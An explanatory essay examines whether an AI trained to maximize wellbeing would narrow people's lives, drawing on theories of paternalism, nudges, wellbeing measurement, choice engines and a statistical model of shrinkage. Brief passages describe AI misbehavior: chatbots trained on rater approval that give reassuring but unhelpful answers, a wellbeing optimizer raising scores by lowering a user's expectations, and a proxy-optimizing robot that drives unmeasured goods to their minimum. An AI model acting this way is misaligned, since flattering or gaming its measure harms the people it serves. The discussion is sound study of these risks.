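# Would an AI that maximizes human wellbeing narrow how people live?

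## Wellbeing, nudges and three senses of narrowing

People ask AI systems for advice about jobs, relationships and long-term plans. A developer could train such a system to improve its users' wellbeing, by which philosophers mean how well a life goes for the person living it. A system that did this for millions of people might also change the range of lives they lead, and people disagree about whether it would narrow that range.

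Suppose Lena, who is 24, has a job offer from an accountancy firm but would rather tour with a band. She asks an AI assistant trained to raise her wellbeing what to do. If she takes the job and rates her life highly for years afterwards, we still wouldn't know whether the assistant had reduced her options, whether it had made her life more like its other users' lives, or whether she could still change course at thirty.

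Researchers have proposed something close to Lena's fictional assistant. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call on the companies behind large language models (the systems that run chatbots) to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing. Developers first train these models to predict text, then adjust how they answer, partly based on which of two answers raters prefer. The proposed mode would reward later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress toward the user's goals.

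### Paternalism and nudges

Interfering with people for their own good is usually called paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives it three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and it is done only because of a belief that it will make the person better off or serve their interests or values. If the assistant hid the band's emails because touring would make Lena miserable, it would meet all three conditions. If Lena had asked it to hold back the band's messages until she had decided, it would not be paternalism, because she would have consented. It would also not be paternalism if the assistant hid the emails because the firm was paying the developer, since the motive would not be Lena's good, but she would have a stronger complaint.

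Dworkin separates soft from hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill, in which a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it sometimes right to stop him even if he knows. A soft version of Lena's assistant might hold her letter turning down the job until it had checked that she understood the offer would lapse, and then send it. A hard version might go on holding it. (Writers on behavioral economics often use the same two words for the cost an intervention puts on the chooser, so that a warning is soft and a fine is hard.)

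Paternalism about means also differs from paternalism about ends. If Lena wants to tour and to pay off her student loan, and wrongly believes that the tour pays well, stopping her from signing the tour contract concerns her means. If she knows the pay is poor and prefers the music anyway, steering her toward the office concerns her ends. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) uses a GPS device as the model of means paternalism, since the driver picks the destination and the device finds the route. However, whether steering concerns means or ends depends on how Lena's end is described. Almost any steering is about means if her end is "a life that goes well", but about ends if it is to play in Leeds on a particular Saturday.

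Most of what an assistant could do to Lena is milder than hiding her mail. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised the term "choice architecture" for how options are presented to a person, including their number, order and wording, and which one takes effect if the person does nothing. They defined a nudge in 2008 as a feature of that architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A common example is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level. The assistant would be nudging Lena if it listed the job first, or if it described the tour as eight months without a salary when it could just as truthfully have said eight months of playing every night. Paying her £500 to accept the job or cancelling the band's van would not be a nudge.

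A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Many employers once waited for new staff to opt in to a pension, but now enrol them and let them opt out. Lena's assistant could draft either an acceptance or a refusal and send it on the last day of the month unless she stopped it. She would have the same options either way, but if she forgot about the letter, her life would go differently depending on which one the assistant had drafted.

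Curated options are a shortlist someone has picked from a larger set. Thaler and Sunstein added curation and personalized defaults to the 2021 edition of their book *Nudge*, which also covers "choice engines", online tools that help people decide. A curated list for Lena might include the accountancy job, the same job with a later start, and part-time bookkeeping with gigs at weekends. She could still choose a full tour, but she would have to bring it up herself.

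Whether a nudge counts as paternalism depends on the definition. Dworkin points out that a warning label on a cigarette pack interferes with nobody's liberty, so it fails his first condition for paternalism. Thaler and Sunstein call their program libertarian paternalism because it keeps every option open and aims at the chooser's good as the chooser sees it. Dworkin remarks that "benevolence" would describe this as well as "paternalism" does. In the broad sense, paternalism is influencing or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good, which covers both nudges and force. This sense is more useful for discussing an AI assistant, which would mostly influence people. People who accept the broad sense still disagree about what should be permitted. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, describes three camps: those who favor mandates and bans, those who favor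 nudges, and antipaternalists who would at most strengthen people's own competence to choose.

### What wellbeing might consist in

To act for Lena's good, a system needs some idea of what her good is. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Roger Crisp sets out the standard test cases for each in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

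Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by how intense it is and how long it lasts. On this view, Lena's question is how the months in the van and the months at the desk would feel. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine. It could give a person any experiences for the rest of their life, such as that of writing a great novel, and they wouldn't know that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, and conclude that something besides experience matters to them. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake. That would explain why people refuse without showing that they are right to. Crisp thinks philosophers now dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this one case.

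Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. The simplest version counts only present desires, and Crisp tests it on a boy who, furious that his mother has kept him from a nightclub, holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. A better version gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Informed desire theories respond to a further case, a young man brought up in a monastery who chooses to stay because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. On these theories, the best life is the one a person would want if they had all the facts. Lena, who has never toured and never worked in an office, is in something like the young man's position. Crisp adds that on a genuine desire theory she must actually have the desire. If she would want the office job with full information but does not want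 it now, giving it to her satisfies no desire of hers, and the claim that it benefits her has to rest on another theory.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. The common complaint is that the list is élitist, since it can include things Lena neither enjoys nor wants and still count them as good for her. Some theorists reply with a hybrid theory, in which the items benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. Others put autonomy on the list, so that running one's own life is itself part of a good life. None of the theories by itself implies anything about whether others may interfere in a person's life. Someone could believe that a life of music is objectively better for Lena than a life of accounting, and also that nobody may push her toward it.

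### How people measure it

Training an AI to maximize wellbeing requires a wellbeing measure, a number that stands in for wellbeing when a developer trains or judges the system. Most candidate measures come from survey research. The OECD (2025), an organization of mostly high-income countries, divides what people report about their own lives into life evaluation (a considered judgment, such as satisfaction with life), affect (feelings and moods) and eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose). Life evaluation is the most widely used. Close to 90% of member states collect life-satisfaction data in national household surveys, according to the *Executive summary* of the OECD's guidelines, but practices for measuring affect and eudaimonia still vary by country.

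The usual life-satisfaction question asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Of the theories above, it fits the desire theory best. The working paper *Life satisfaction theories* argues that treating life satisfaction as wellbeing amounts to a desire theory about one's life as a whole. The rating leaves out how the days feel, except to the extent that the person considers this when answering. It also leaves out anything on an objective list that the person does not notice or care about. People also use the scale differently, so Lena may answer 7 when her equally satisfied bandmate answers 8. The OECD recognises this last problem but still regards the data as meaningful for policy.

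Mood reports come closer to hedonism. Researchers ask people how they feel now, sometimes through phone prompts during the day, or how they felt yesterday. These reports don't capture what the person thinks of the experience behind the feelings. Anderson and colleagues give the examples of a woman in labor and an athlete in the gym, who may be in pain and yet deeply happy with what they are doing. Lena could report a bad mood every evening of a cold, tiring month on tour and still not want to give that month up. Somebody in Nozick's machine, by contrast, could report a perfect mood for life.

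Governments that want to compare policies add up such ratings. The WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a change of one point on the 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* explains how UK officials valued it at £13,000. They chose a figure between a low one, in line with the value they already gave to a year of healthy life, and a high one, taken from estimates of what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The Centre for Economic Performance's *Children's wellbeing* gives the current value as £15,920 in 2024 prices and notes that children have had no equivalent.

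In a made-up example, Lena would rate her life 7 in each of three years at the firm, which makes 21. If she toured, she would rate the first year 9, then 5 when the band broke up, then 6, which makes 20. Without any discount for later years, the job comes out ahead by one WELLBY, or £15,920. The sum counts every point and every person equally, which the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes as the classical utilitarian approach. So a rise from 3 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 8 to 9. The total also doesn't depend on what filled the years, so two lives with nothing in common can both come to 21. Nor does it include the options Lena still has at the end of the three years, unless having options changes how she rates her life.

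### What people choose, say and would want

An assistant might skip the theories and give Lena what she wants, but there are three kinds of preference it could go by. Revealed preferences are what people want, as inferred from their choices. Crisp says economists came to rely on them because anyone can observe a choice, whereas pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare. Stated preferences are what people say they want. Reflective preferences are what people want, or would want, after informed and careful thought.

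These can differ in ordinary cases. Sunstein describes an imaginary American, Pamela Harston, who knows she is eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax benefit for people on low and moderate incomes. She is busy and not quite sure how to apply, and for a long time she has been meaning to do it next month. Her conduct suggests that she does not want the money. But if asked, she would presumably say that she does, and an hour of careful thought would hardly change her mind. If the government paid the credit automatically and let people decline it, Harston would almost certainly keep it, and her revealed preference would reverse although nothing about her had changed.

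All three could differ for Lena. She tells the assistant that she wants security, but she has left the firm's contract unopened for ten days and spent every evening rehearsing. After a long talk with two touring musicians and a look at her bank balance, she might want to ask the firm to hold the job for a year, an option she has not yet considered.

### Three senses of narrowing

The complaint that AI guidance would narrow people's lives could refer to any of these changes:

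- Fewer options within reach. Lena could have toured last month, and now she cannot.
- Lives that become more alike. Lena and the assistant's other users end up in similar jobs, with similar habits and plans.
- A person's shrinking ability to choose otherwise later. At thirty Lena finds it harder to change course, perhaps because she has lost the habit of weighing such things herself, or because she has built her life around not having to.

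Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, offer some support for distinguishing options from ability. In their model of autonomy, they separate the capacity to govern one's own life from the outside resources it depends on. They also separate having the capacity from exercising it, so a person may be able to decide and still live by someone else's decisions. Whether lives are alike is a different kind of question because it concerns a population, and nobody could answer it by studying Lena alone.

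Each of the three kinds of narrowing can happen without the others. If the band splits up before the tour, Lena loses an option, but her life doesn't become more like anyone else's, and she can still make decisions as well as before. If ten thousand graduates each consider a full range of careers, think hard and choose accountancy, their lives become more alike, but none of them loses an option or the ability to leave. An assistant might find each user a different, well-suited career, making their lives more varied, while the users slowly lose the ability to judge careers for themselves.

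The changes can even go in opposite directions. Lena's assistant might tell her about forty kinds of work she had never heard of, and rank them by the same average life-satisfaction scores it uses for every user. If most users chose the top-ranked option, the assistant would have given each of them more to choose from but made their lives more alike.

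## The case for AI that guides people toward better lives

Supporters of AI guidance want a system that learns what a user such as Lena cares about, corrects the mistakes she is likely to make in pursuing it, and leaves the decision to her. It would not rank careers by the same averages for every user.

### Choice engines

Sunstein has made the most detailed case for this kind of help. He outlined the idea in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed it in *Brave New World?*, a longer article that he circulated in 2024 and published in a law journal in 2025. A choice engine takes information about a person and recommends one or more options. For example, a laptop buyer might ask for something under $1,200 and under three pounds, with eight hours of battery life, and get a short list.

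An engine that only offers a menu is not paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks before someone picks a pension plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one would forbid the plan or make it very hard to choose. Sunstein mostly defends the gentler kinds, though he calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which large enough harms could overcome.

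A choice engine in this sense can set a default as well as filter a catalog. Sunstein suggests that an employer could enroll each worker in the plan most likely to improve that worker's wellbeing, given everything the employer knows, and let the worker opt out. That plan may differ from the one the worker's own choices would suggest, because people often pick plans without appreciating the risks.

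### Who knows best

Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that such engines fit the liberal tradition, whose case for free choice is partly about knowledge. John Stuart Mill thought that ordinary people know far more about their own lives than anyone else can. As Sunstein recounts in The New York Review of Books (2013), Mill warned that outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong either in general or for a particular person. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly argued that central planners cannot gather the knowledge of local circumstances that millions of people hold separately.

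If Lena should decide because she knows the most about her life, the case for leaving her alone weakens once a machine can predict how her life will go better than she can. An assistant with years of her messages and bank statements might forecast how she would feel in the fifth month of a tour. It would also have figures on what touring musicians earn. Mill's officials could only have applied general assumptions about young musicians.

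Sunstein does not conclude that the machine should decide. He also rests freedom of choice on autonomy and dignity, and these would give Lena the last word even if the assistant's forecast were better than hers. So better knowledge justifies the advice, while autonomy and dignity justify the opt-out. (Brendan McCord objects, in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, that people only become good at choosing by doing it.)

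### Costs to a future self

In Sunstein's account, the advice would mainly correct internalities. An internality is a harm that people impose on their own future selves, whereas an externality is a harm they impose on others. One common cause of internalities is present bias, which means caring less about one's own future than any reasonable discount rate could explain.

Cars provide an example with numbers. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price, even after the researchers had discounted the future at 4 percent a year. Suppose one car costs $3,000 more than another and saves $800 a year in fuel for ten years. At 4 percent, those savings are worth about $6,490 today, so the efficient car would leave its owner about $3,490 better off. But a buyer with the bias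 in the study would value the savings at somewhere between $1,040 and $2,530, and would buy the other car. The lost $3,490 is the internality. A choice engine could show the ten-year cost beside the price, or put the efficient car at the top of the list. (Sunstein's own illustration is a car that costs $800 more and saves $8,000 over ten years. If the savings came evenly, even this buyer would take it.)

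Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence that car buyers are short-sighted is mixed. Buyers respond to changes in gas prices, which suggests that they think about running costs. But many people pass up hybrids that would save them money, and researchers have struggled to find anything about the standard car that would explain it. In another study, researchers took aggressive steps to inform buyers about fuel economy, but the buyers still chose the same cars. That could mean that they had already taken fuel into account, or that information has little effect on people who discount the future too heavily.

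The concept also depends on treating Lena at 24 and Lena at 54 as one person. If the younger Lena regards the older one as a stranger, she can neglect the older woman's welfare without being mistaken about her own. Sunstein raises this possibility but assumes it doesn't hold, suggesting that rational people add up their wellbeing across their whole lives.

### Different help for different people

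Governments already try to reduce internalities with labels, taxes and bans, but these treat everyone alike. Sunstein collects evidence that this can go badly. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who need the help. Home energy reports save people money on average, yet some households would pay not to receive them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks also change habits more among people without self-control problems, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them.

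An average can hide whom a policy affects and how. If a warning label cuts soda sales by a tenth, the whole reduction might come from people who enjoyed one soda a week, while heavy drinkers drink as much as before and feel ashamed. The policy would look like a success even though it made both groups worse off.

A personalized engine could leave the weekly soda drinker alone and intervene only when a heavy soda drinker was shopping. It could also adjust how much it tells people. Sunstein imagines a "Keep It Simple" version and a "Tell Me Everything" version. Users could choose between them or start in the one the AI predicts they would choose if well informed. If personalization works, it also gives supporters an answer to the worry that guided lives will become more alike, because separate defaults for each person need not push everybody the same way, as a single default for a whole country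 does.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

Supporters also argue that critics have no neutral alternative. Somebody has to decide which job Lena's assistant lists first and what happens to her letter if she forgets about it. Phones, mortgages and rental-car contracts already come with defaults, and Sunstein thinks these might as well be good ones.

Anderson and colleagues point out that a developer who trains a model by rewarding whatever the user likes at the end of a turn has already decided whose interests count and over what period, without ever discussing it. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues add in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that systems that give people information and advice shape how those people see their options. They argue that where values conflict, the designers of such a system cannot avoid choosing among them.

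This argument is sound, but it doesn't by itself justify an assistant that maximizes wellbeing. A list of jobs needs some order, but it could be alphabetical instead of ranked by how good each job would be for Lena. The assistant could also send nothing until she had picked a letter. Some influence would remain, since people favor the top of a list whatever its order. But defenders of aiming that influence at her wellbeing still have to show that this would serve her better than alphabetical order. They also can't treat all influence as equal in size, because a cafeteria affects lunch, while an assistant that Lena consults about everything could affect most of what she does.

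### The dangers Sunstein concedes

Sunstein is optimistic about choice engines, but he warns that they might be too coarse. An engine that relies on age and income would repeat the faults of a uniform rule while appearing to be personal. Choice engines might also be biased, since researchers have found some human biases in language models, and there may be others that nobody has named yet.

The third danger is that the people who build an engine may want users' money or time. To see how easily this could happen, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It produced ten tactics, such as showing much more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total. It also included some remarks about ethics, which a seller could ignore. An engine that had learned a customer's biases in order to correct them could use that knowledge to exploit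 them.

He wants to deal with this by extending ordinary consumer protection law to AI. Regulators might, for instance, restrict hidden fees or options that are worse than an alternative in every respect. He writes in *Liberal AI* that illiberal AI already exists.

### Training for wellbeing

Sunstein's examples are mostly purchases and pensions. Several proposals from 2026 deal with advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions. Their authors start from the complaint that developers train chatbots on the judgments of raters, who reward whichever answer sounds better at the time. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may well be true. After weeks of such answers, the user may still not have taken an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single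 reply would have shown that harm. Companies that charge by usage or track retention have a further reason to keep conversations pleasant. Anderson and colleagues also cite trials in which people readily followed AI advice but were no better off.

Anderson and colleagues propose asking consenting users days or weeks later how things turned out. It is hard to tell which replies affected the outcome. If Lena says in March that she regrets turning down the job, the developer has to work out which of the two hundred replies she read in January contributed to that regret. They describe several solutions that take different amounts of effort. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to take another person's perspective, although researchers would first have to check that these features predict outcomes people care about.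 A developer could also train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how it will end, and use those predictions to reward the system along the way. The most demanding method is to gather real outcomes and train the system to prefer whole conversations that ended in less regret or more clarity. All of these methods require someone to specify beforehand what a good outcome is.

Users of the proposed mode would pick a role for the assistant. As a concierge, it would write Lena's refusal letter on request. As a collaborator, it would think the decision through with her, and as a coach, it might ask why she had left the firm's contract unopened for ten days. A coach would have to give a short reason for pushing back, based on the evidence or on goals she had stated, and she could overrule it or switch roles at any time. Anderson and colleagues think these features answer most of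 the charge of paternalism. They admit that some of it remains because the role labels and the default role will steer people, and they want developers to audit those too.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in their own names, contributed to *Positive Alignment*. The paper argues that work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and should also aim to help people flourish. It compares the AI to a lawyer hired for judgment as well as obedience, with the client still making the final choice.

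They separate "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to hold them to their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Lena might tell her assistant in September to make her save £200 a month, and it could object in October if she wanted to spend the money on an amplifier. They also suggest judging an assistant partly by whether people become able to do the task without it. A developer who applied that test would help users stay able to choose differently later.

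Laukkonen and colleagues share some of the critics' worries. They warn that assistants optimized for a narrow stand-in for success could shrink a user's moral horizons, and that any central definition of the good life will end in paternalism or authoritarianism. They propose many sources of guidance instead. Communities could write their own sets of values for a general-purpose model, and a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. This would give more people the power to define a good life, though the child taught with that package would still be living by goals someone else chose.

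They leave the hardest questions open. They ask when a system may resist what a user wants now for the sake of the user's longer-term flourishing, and what should happen if its assessment contradicts the user's own. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing and who is accountable if the system fails.

Jacob Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) addresses the motives of the companies involved by proposing that conversational agents be treated as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a lawyer, has expertise that the client lacks and a legal duty to use it in the client's interest. An AI agent would have to act in good faith for the user, protect private information, and disclose or avoid conflicts of interest. If payday lenders had funded the platform, the agent would have to disclose this to a user who asked about small-business loans. Companies could still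 try to keep people engaged, but only where this did not conflict with the user's interests. Erickson answers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer by saying that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent.

This would address Sunstein's third danger more directly than an opt-out does, because users can't opt out of a conflict of interest they have never heard of. It helps less when a loyal adviser and a client disagree about what is good for the client. Erickson considers a user who asks for the best vape. He thinks the agent should warn of the risks and then answer, because it is an adviser and not a moral authority. It could still refuse illegal or highly unethical requests, and it should not give advice on self-harm. He suggests drawing the line by how severe, likely and immediate a harm is and whether it falls on other people, but does not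 say where the line would fall.

### Coercion for people's own ends

The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), a book about governments rather than AI, thinks it is a mistake to stop at advice. She begins with a man about to drink antifreeze that he mistakes for a sports drink. If he refused to believe her warning, she would grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary cases are similar, and that people who smoke or run up ruinous debts are also defeating their own purposes through errors of thinking. Warning them often doesn't help, in her view. When she wrote, about 20 percent of American adults still smoked after decades of health education. She would ban cigarettes and limit how much people can borrow.

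She thinks nudges offer "the worst of both worlds" because they work through people's biases, and so fail to respect their reason, yet still leave people free to ruin their health. She also doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between acceptable and unacceptable paternalism. Many motorcyclists who ride without a helmet know the risk but have never vividly imagined the injury. Whether they count as informed depends on what "informed" means, and she finds no neutral definition, which leaves costs and benefits as the only test.

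According to Sunstein's summary in The New York Review of Books, Conly allows coercion only against activities that conflict with people's own long-term ends. The coercion must also work, do more good than harm (counting people's frustration as a harm) and be better than the alternatives. Conly could not justify forcing Lena into accountancy on the ground that it is a worthier life than music, but she might justify stopping Lena from taking out a loan she could never repay to buy the band a van.

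Sunstein accepts much of her diagnosis but usually prefers to let people opt out. People's tastes and circumstances vary too much for one ban to suit everyone, and someone who keeps putting off a diet may care more about good meals than about losing weight. Free choice also lets people learn and gives them a way out when officials make mistakes. A cigarette ban would be hard to enforce and could create a black market. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that the state would be condemning and jailing people for imprudence or for selling others what they wanted. The reviewer also points out that some people rank something above their own health, such as cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and argues that directing one's own life may be part of what makes it good.

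Another reason for the AI proposals to stop short of coercion is that Conly wants a democratically elected legislature to do the coercing, and an AI company has no such mandate. Anderson and colleagues, like Laukkonen and colleagues, base authority over users on consent, which would not cover forcing people who had changed their minds.

### What supporters still have to show

Evidence that uniform rules fit people badly does not show that personalized ones fit them well. When Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, it suggested eight breeds, and he thought the answer was excellent. But anyone who typed the same two facts would probably have received much the same list, and someone who likes dogs can easily tell whether it is any good. Career advice is harder to judge. In *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, Sunstein and Paul (2024)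 argue that for certain decisions there is no determinate answer to whether people are better off "as judged by themselves". Lena's choice between touring and the job at the firm may be one of these. Three years of either might make her glad she chose it, in which case a follow-up survey would score either recommendation as a success.

The opt-out also has to work in practice. Defaults are powerful because people tend to do nothing, and Sunstein notes that the same inertia can keep people in a pension plan that harms them. A low opt-out rate could mean that the default suits nearly everyone or that nearly everyone has ignored it. A better test of the opt-out would be how often people reject a recommendation when it is wrong for them.

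Someone must also have the authority to decide what counts as a bias. If Lena gives up a pension to play music, she may be neglecting her future self, or she may love music more than security, and her choice looks the same either way. Sunstein uses this point against Conly when he defends the reluctant dieter, but a choice engine also has to separate biases from tastes. Conly's doubts about what it means to be informed are just as much a problem for Sunstein. Anderson and colleagues would have the assistant follow the goals users state, which at least come from the users themselves. But Lena told her assistant she wanted security and then spent every evening rehearsing, so it would still have to decide whether the stated goal or the rehearsing was the mistake.

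## The case that such guidance narrows lives

One wrong guess about Lena would mostly be her problem. Critics of AI guidance worry more about a system that makes such guesses for millions of people over many years. Put together, their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system steers many people toward whichever life it predicts will score highest on its wellbeing measure.
2. Most of them usually go along with it.
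3. The system has much better information about how people fare on average than about how a particular person would fare in an unusual life.
4. The measure leaves out some of what makes unusual lives good.
5. People who let the system decide get less practice at deciding, and become worse at it.
6. So fewer people lead unusual lives than would do well in them, and people find it harder to choose differently later.

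Thin information (premise 3) and gaps in the measure (premise 4) would each make lives more alike. People who stopped using their own judgment (premise 5) would become less able to change course. A defender of AI guidance has to answer all three points, unless people mostly ignore the advice. The argument concerns the number of options people have only indirectly. For example, if few graduates go on tour, small venues close, and later musicians like Lena have nowhere to play.

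### Thin information

Suppose everyone chooses between a conventional life, such as the accountancy job, and an unconventional one, such as the tour. Let D be how many points higher a person would score in the unconventional life. Suppose D is normally distributed with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, numbers invented here for illustration. The average person would then score half a point lower on tour, but 30.9% of people would score higher.

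An optimizer that knew everyone's D would send exactly those 30.9% on tour. A real optimizer would have only a reading of each person's D, based on sources such as messages and bank statements, and each reading would include random error. The reliability of the readings, r, is the share of their variation that comes from real differences in D between people. It ranges from 0, when the readings are pure noise, to 1, when they are perfect.

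The best estimate for any one person starts at the population average and moves only part of the way toward that person's reading:

estimate of D = −0.5 + r × (reading + 0.5)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose Lena's reading is +1.5, meaning that all the assistant's data about her suggests she would be much happier touring. At r = 0.2, her estimate is −0.1, so the optimizer recommends the job. It would recommend the tour only if her reading were above +2. At r = 0.05, her reading would have to be above +9.5, almost the full length of a 0 to 10 scale.

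Because of shrinkage, the estimates vary less than the truth does. Their mean is still −0.5, but their standard deviation is only √r. The optimizer recommends the tour to anyone whose estimate is above zero, which gives these results:

| Reliability r | Share of people steered to the unconventional life | Average gain per person, in points, over steering everyone to the conventional life |
|---|---|---|
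| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 24.0% | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 28.8% | 0.161 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.198 |

At r = 0.2, at least 17.7% of the population would score higher on tour but be told to take the job. Among people with the same reading as Lena, the average true D is −0.1. Some of them would thrive on tour, but the optimizer can't identify them from its data, so it gets the highest expected score by sending everyone in this group to the office. If it sent the 30.9% of the population with the highest estimates on tour to keep the "right" share of unusual lives, the average gain would fall from 0.030 points to 0.003. If it picked the 30.9% at random, people would lose 0.15 points on average.

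Whether this counts as narrowing depends on what people would do without the optimizer. Suppose their hunches about themselves were as reliable as the optimizer's readings (r = 0.2), but they took those hunches at face value. Then 41.2% would go on tour, and the average score would be about 0.03 points lower than if everyone had taken the job. So some of the variety that guidance removes would have come from people trusting their hunches too much. But if parents and friends were already pushing nearly everyone toward office jobs, even a poorly informed optimizer might send more people on tour than would have gone otherwise.

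We can't measure r directly for a choice like Lena's, because no one can live both lives, but some studies measure related things. In *Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters*, models trained on 23,568 people whose children had left home explained 36% of the variation in life satisfaction, compared with 25 to 30% in earlier work. With an r of 0.36, about 20% of people would go on tour. But these models predict which people are more satisfied than others. A model could learn that healthy people are more satisfied than sick ones and still be unable to predict whether Lena would be better off in a van.

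Other studies found that models predict individuals poorly. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) found that even rich data on people over many years predicted little about how their lives turned out, and that machine learning added little to a simple procedure. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked this "digital twin" and the participant the same new questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between twin and human averaged 0.20, so the twins captured about 4% of the variation between people. An AI that captured only that much would send fewer than one person in a hundred on tour. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the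 answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to copy.

Supporters reply that better personalization raises r. In the illustration, at r = 0.8 the optimizer sends almost as many people on tour as would do better there, and at r = 1 thin information causes no narrowing. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, but all of these models date from 2025. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cautions against treating the correlations it reports as an upper limit for every design. An assistant with years of Lena's messages would also have far more information about her than a survey provides.

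The most recent evidence is still consistent with the worry. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (September 2026) had six current models read profiles of real survey respondents and predict how each had rated their life from 1 to 10. The predictions were much less spread out than the real ratings. The shrinkage formula implies that even a good forecaster's predictions should be somewhat compressed, so this doesn't prove that the models are bad at forecasting. But an adviser that relied on such predictions would underestimate how many people are exceptional.

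More data about Lena also won't remove some limits on prediction. A band may break up in its ninth month because the drummer's mother falls ill, and nobody could have predicted that from anything written in January. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* makes the general point that noise in people's behavior limits how well any model can match them. Data on unusual lives is also scarce because few people lead them, and an optimizer that sends 1.3% of its users on tour will keep it scarce. The records it collects will come from the few people with extreme readings, who may not be much like Lena.

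### What the measure leaves out

Now suppose the optimizer has perfect information, but its measure misses 0.5 points of good in the unconventional life. For Lena, that good might be having made something, or having a good story to tell at fifty. Half the population would then be better off on tour, but the optimizer sends only the 30.9% who score higher on the measure. The result is that 19.1% of people end up in the wrong life, and more data about them would not help.

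The loss in this example is modest. The misdirected people give up about a quarter of a point on average. Compared with sending everybody to the firm, steering by the measure raises true wellbeing by 0.35 points per person, and perfect steering would raise it by 0.40. Someone who cared only about average wellbeing might well accept this, but nearly two-fifths of the unusual lives that perfect steering would produce are missing, which would matter to anyone who cared how many such lives there are.

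Goodhart's law explains why the damage could become much worse. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, an idea popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, and two matter most here. In the "regressional" kind, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the options with the best scores are partly those the measure overrates. In the "extremal" kind, strong optimization creates conditions in which the old correlation no longer holds. Life-satisfaction ratings may track wellbeing quite well among people who have never been coached, but that correlation might no longer hold for Lena if an assistant found it could raise her rating by persuading her to expect less from life.

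*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If huge gaps are common enough, most of the very highest scores belong to cases where the measure is badly wrong. In the tour example, the gap is half a point for everybody, so optimizing the measure still helps.

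A system that could arrange someone's whole week would have many more chances to trade away whatever its measure ignores than a system choosing between two options. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose objective includes only some of the things that the person it works for cares about. Because resources are limited, the robot can give up a little of an omitted good to get more of something that counts, as long as any of the omitted good remains. The paper proves that if the optimization settles, it settles where every omitted good is at its minimum. Under further conditions, there is no limit to how badly off the person can end up, provided the omitted goods can fall far enough.

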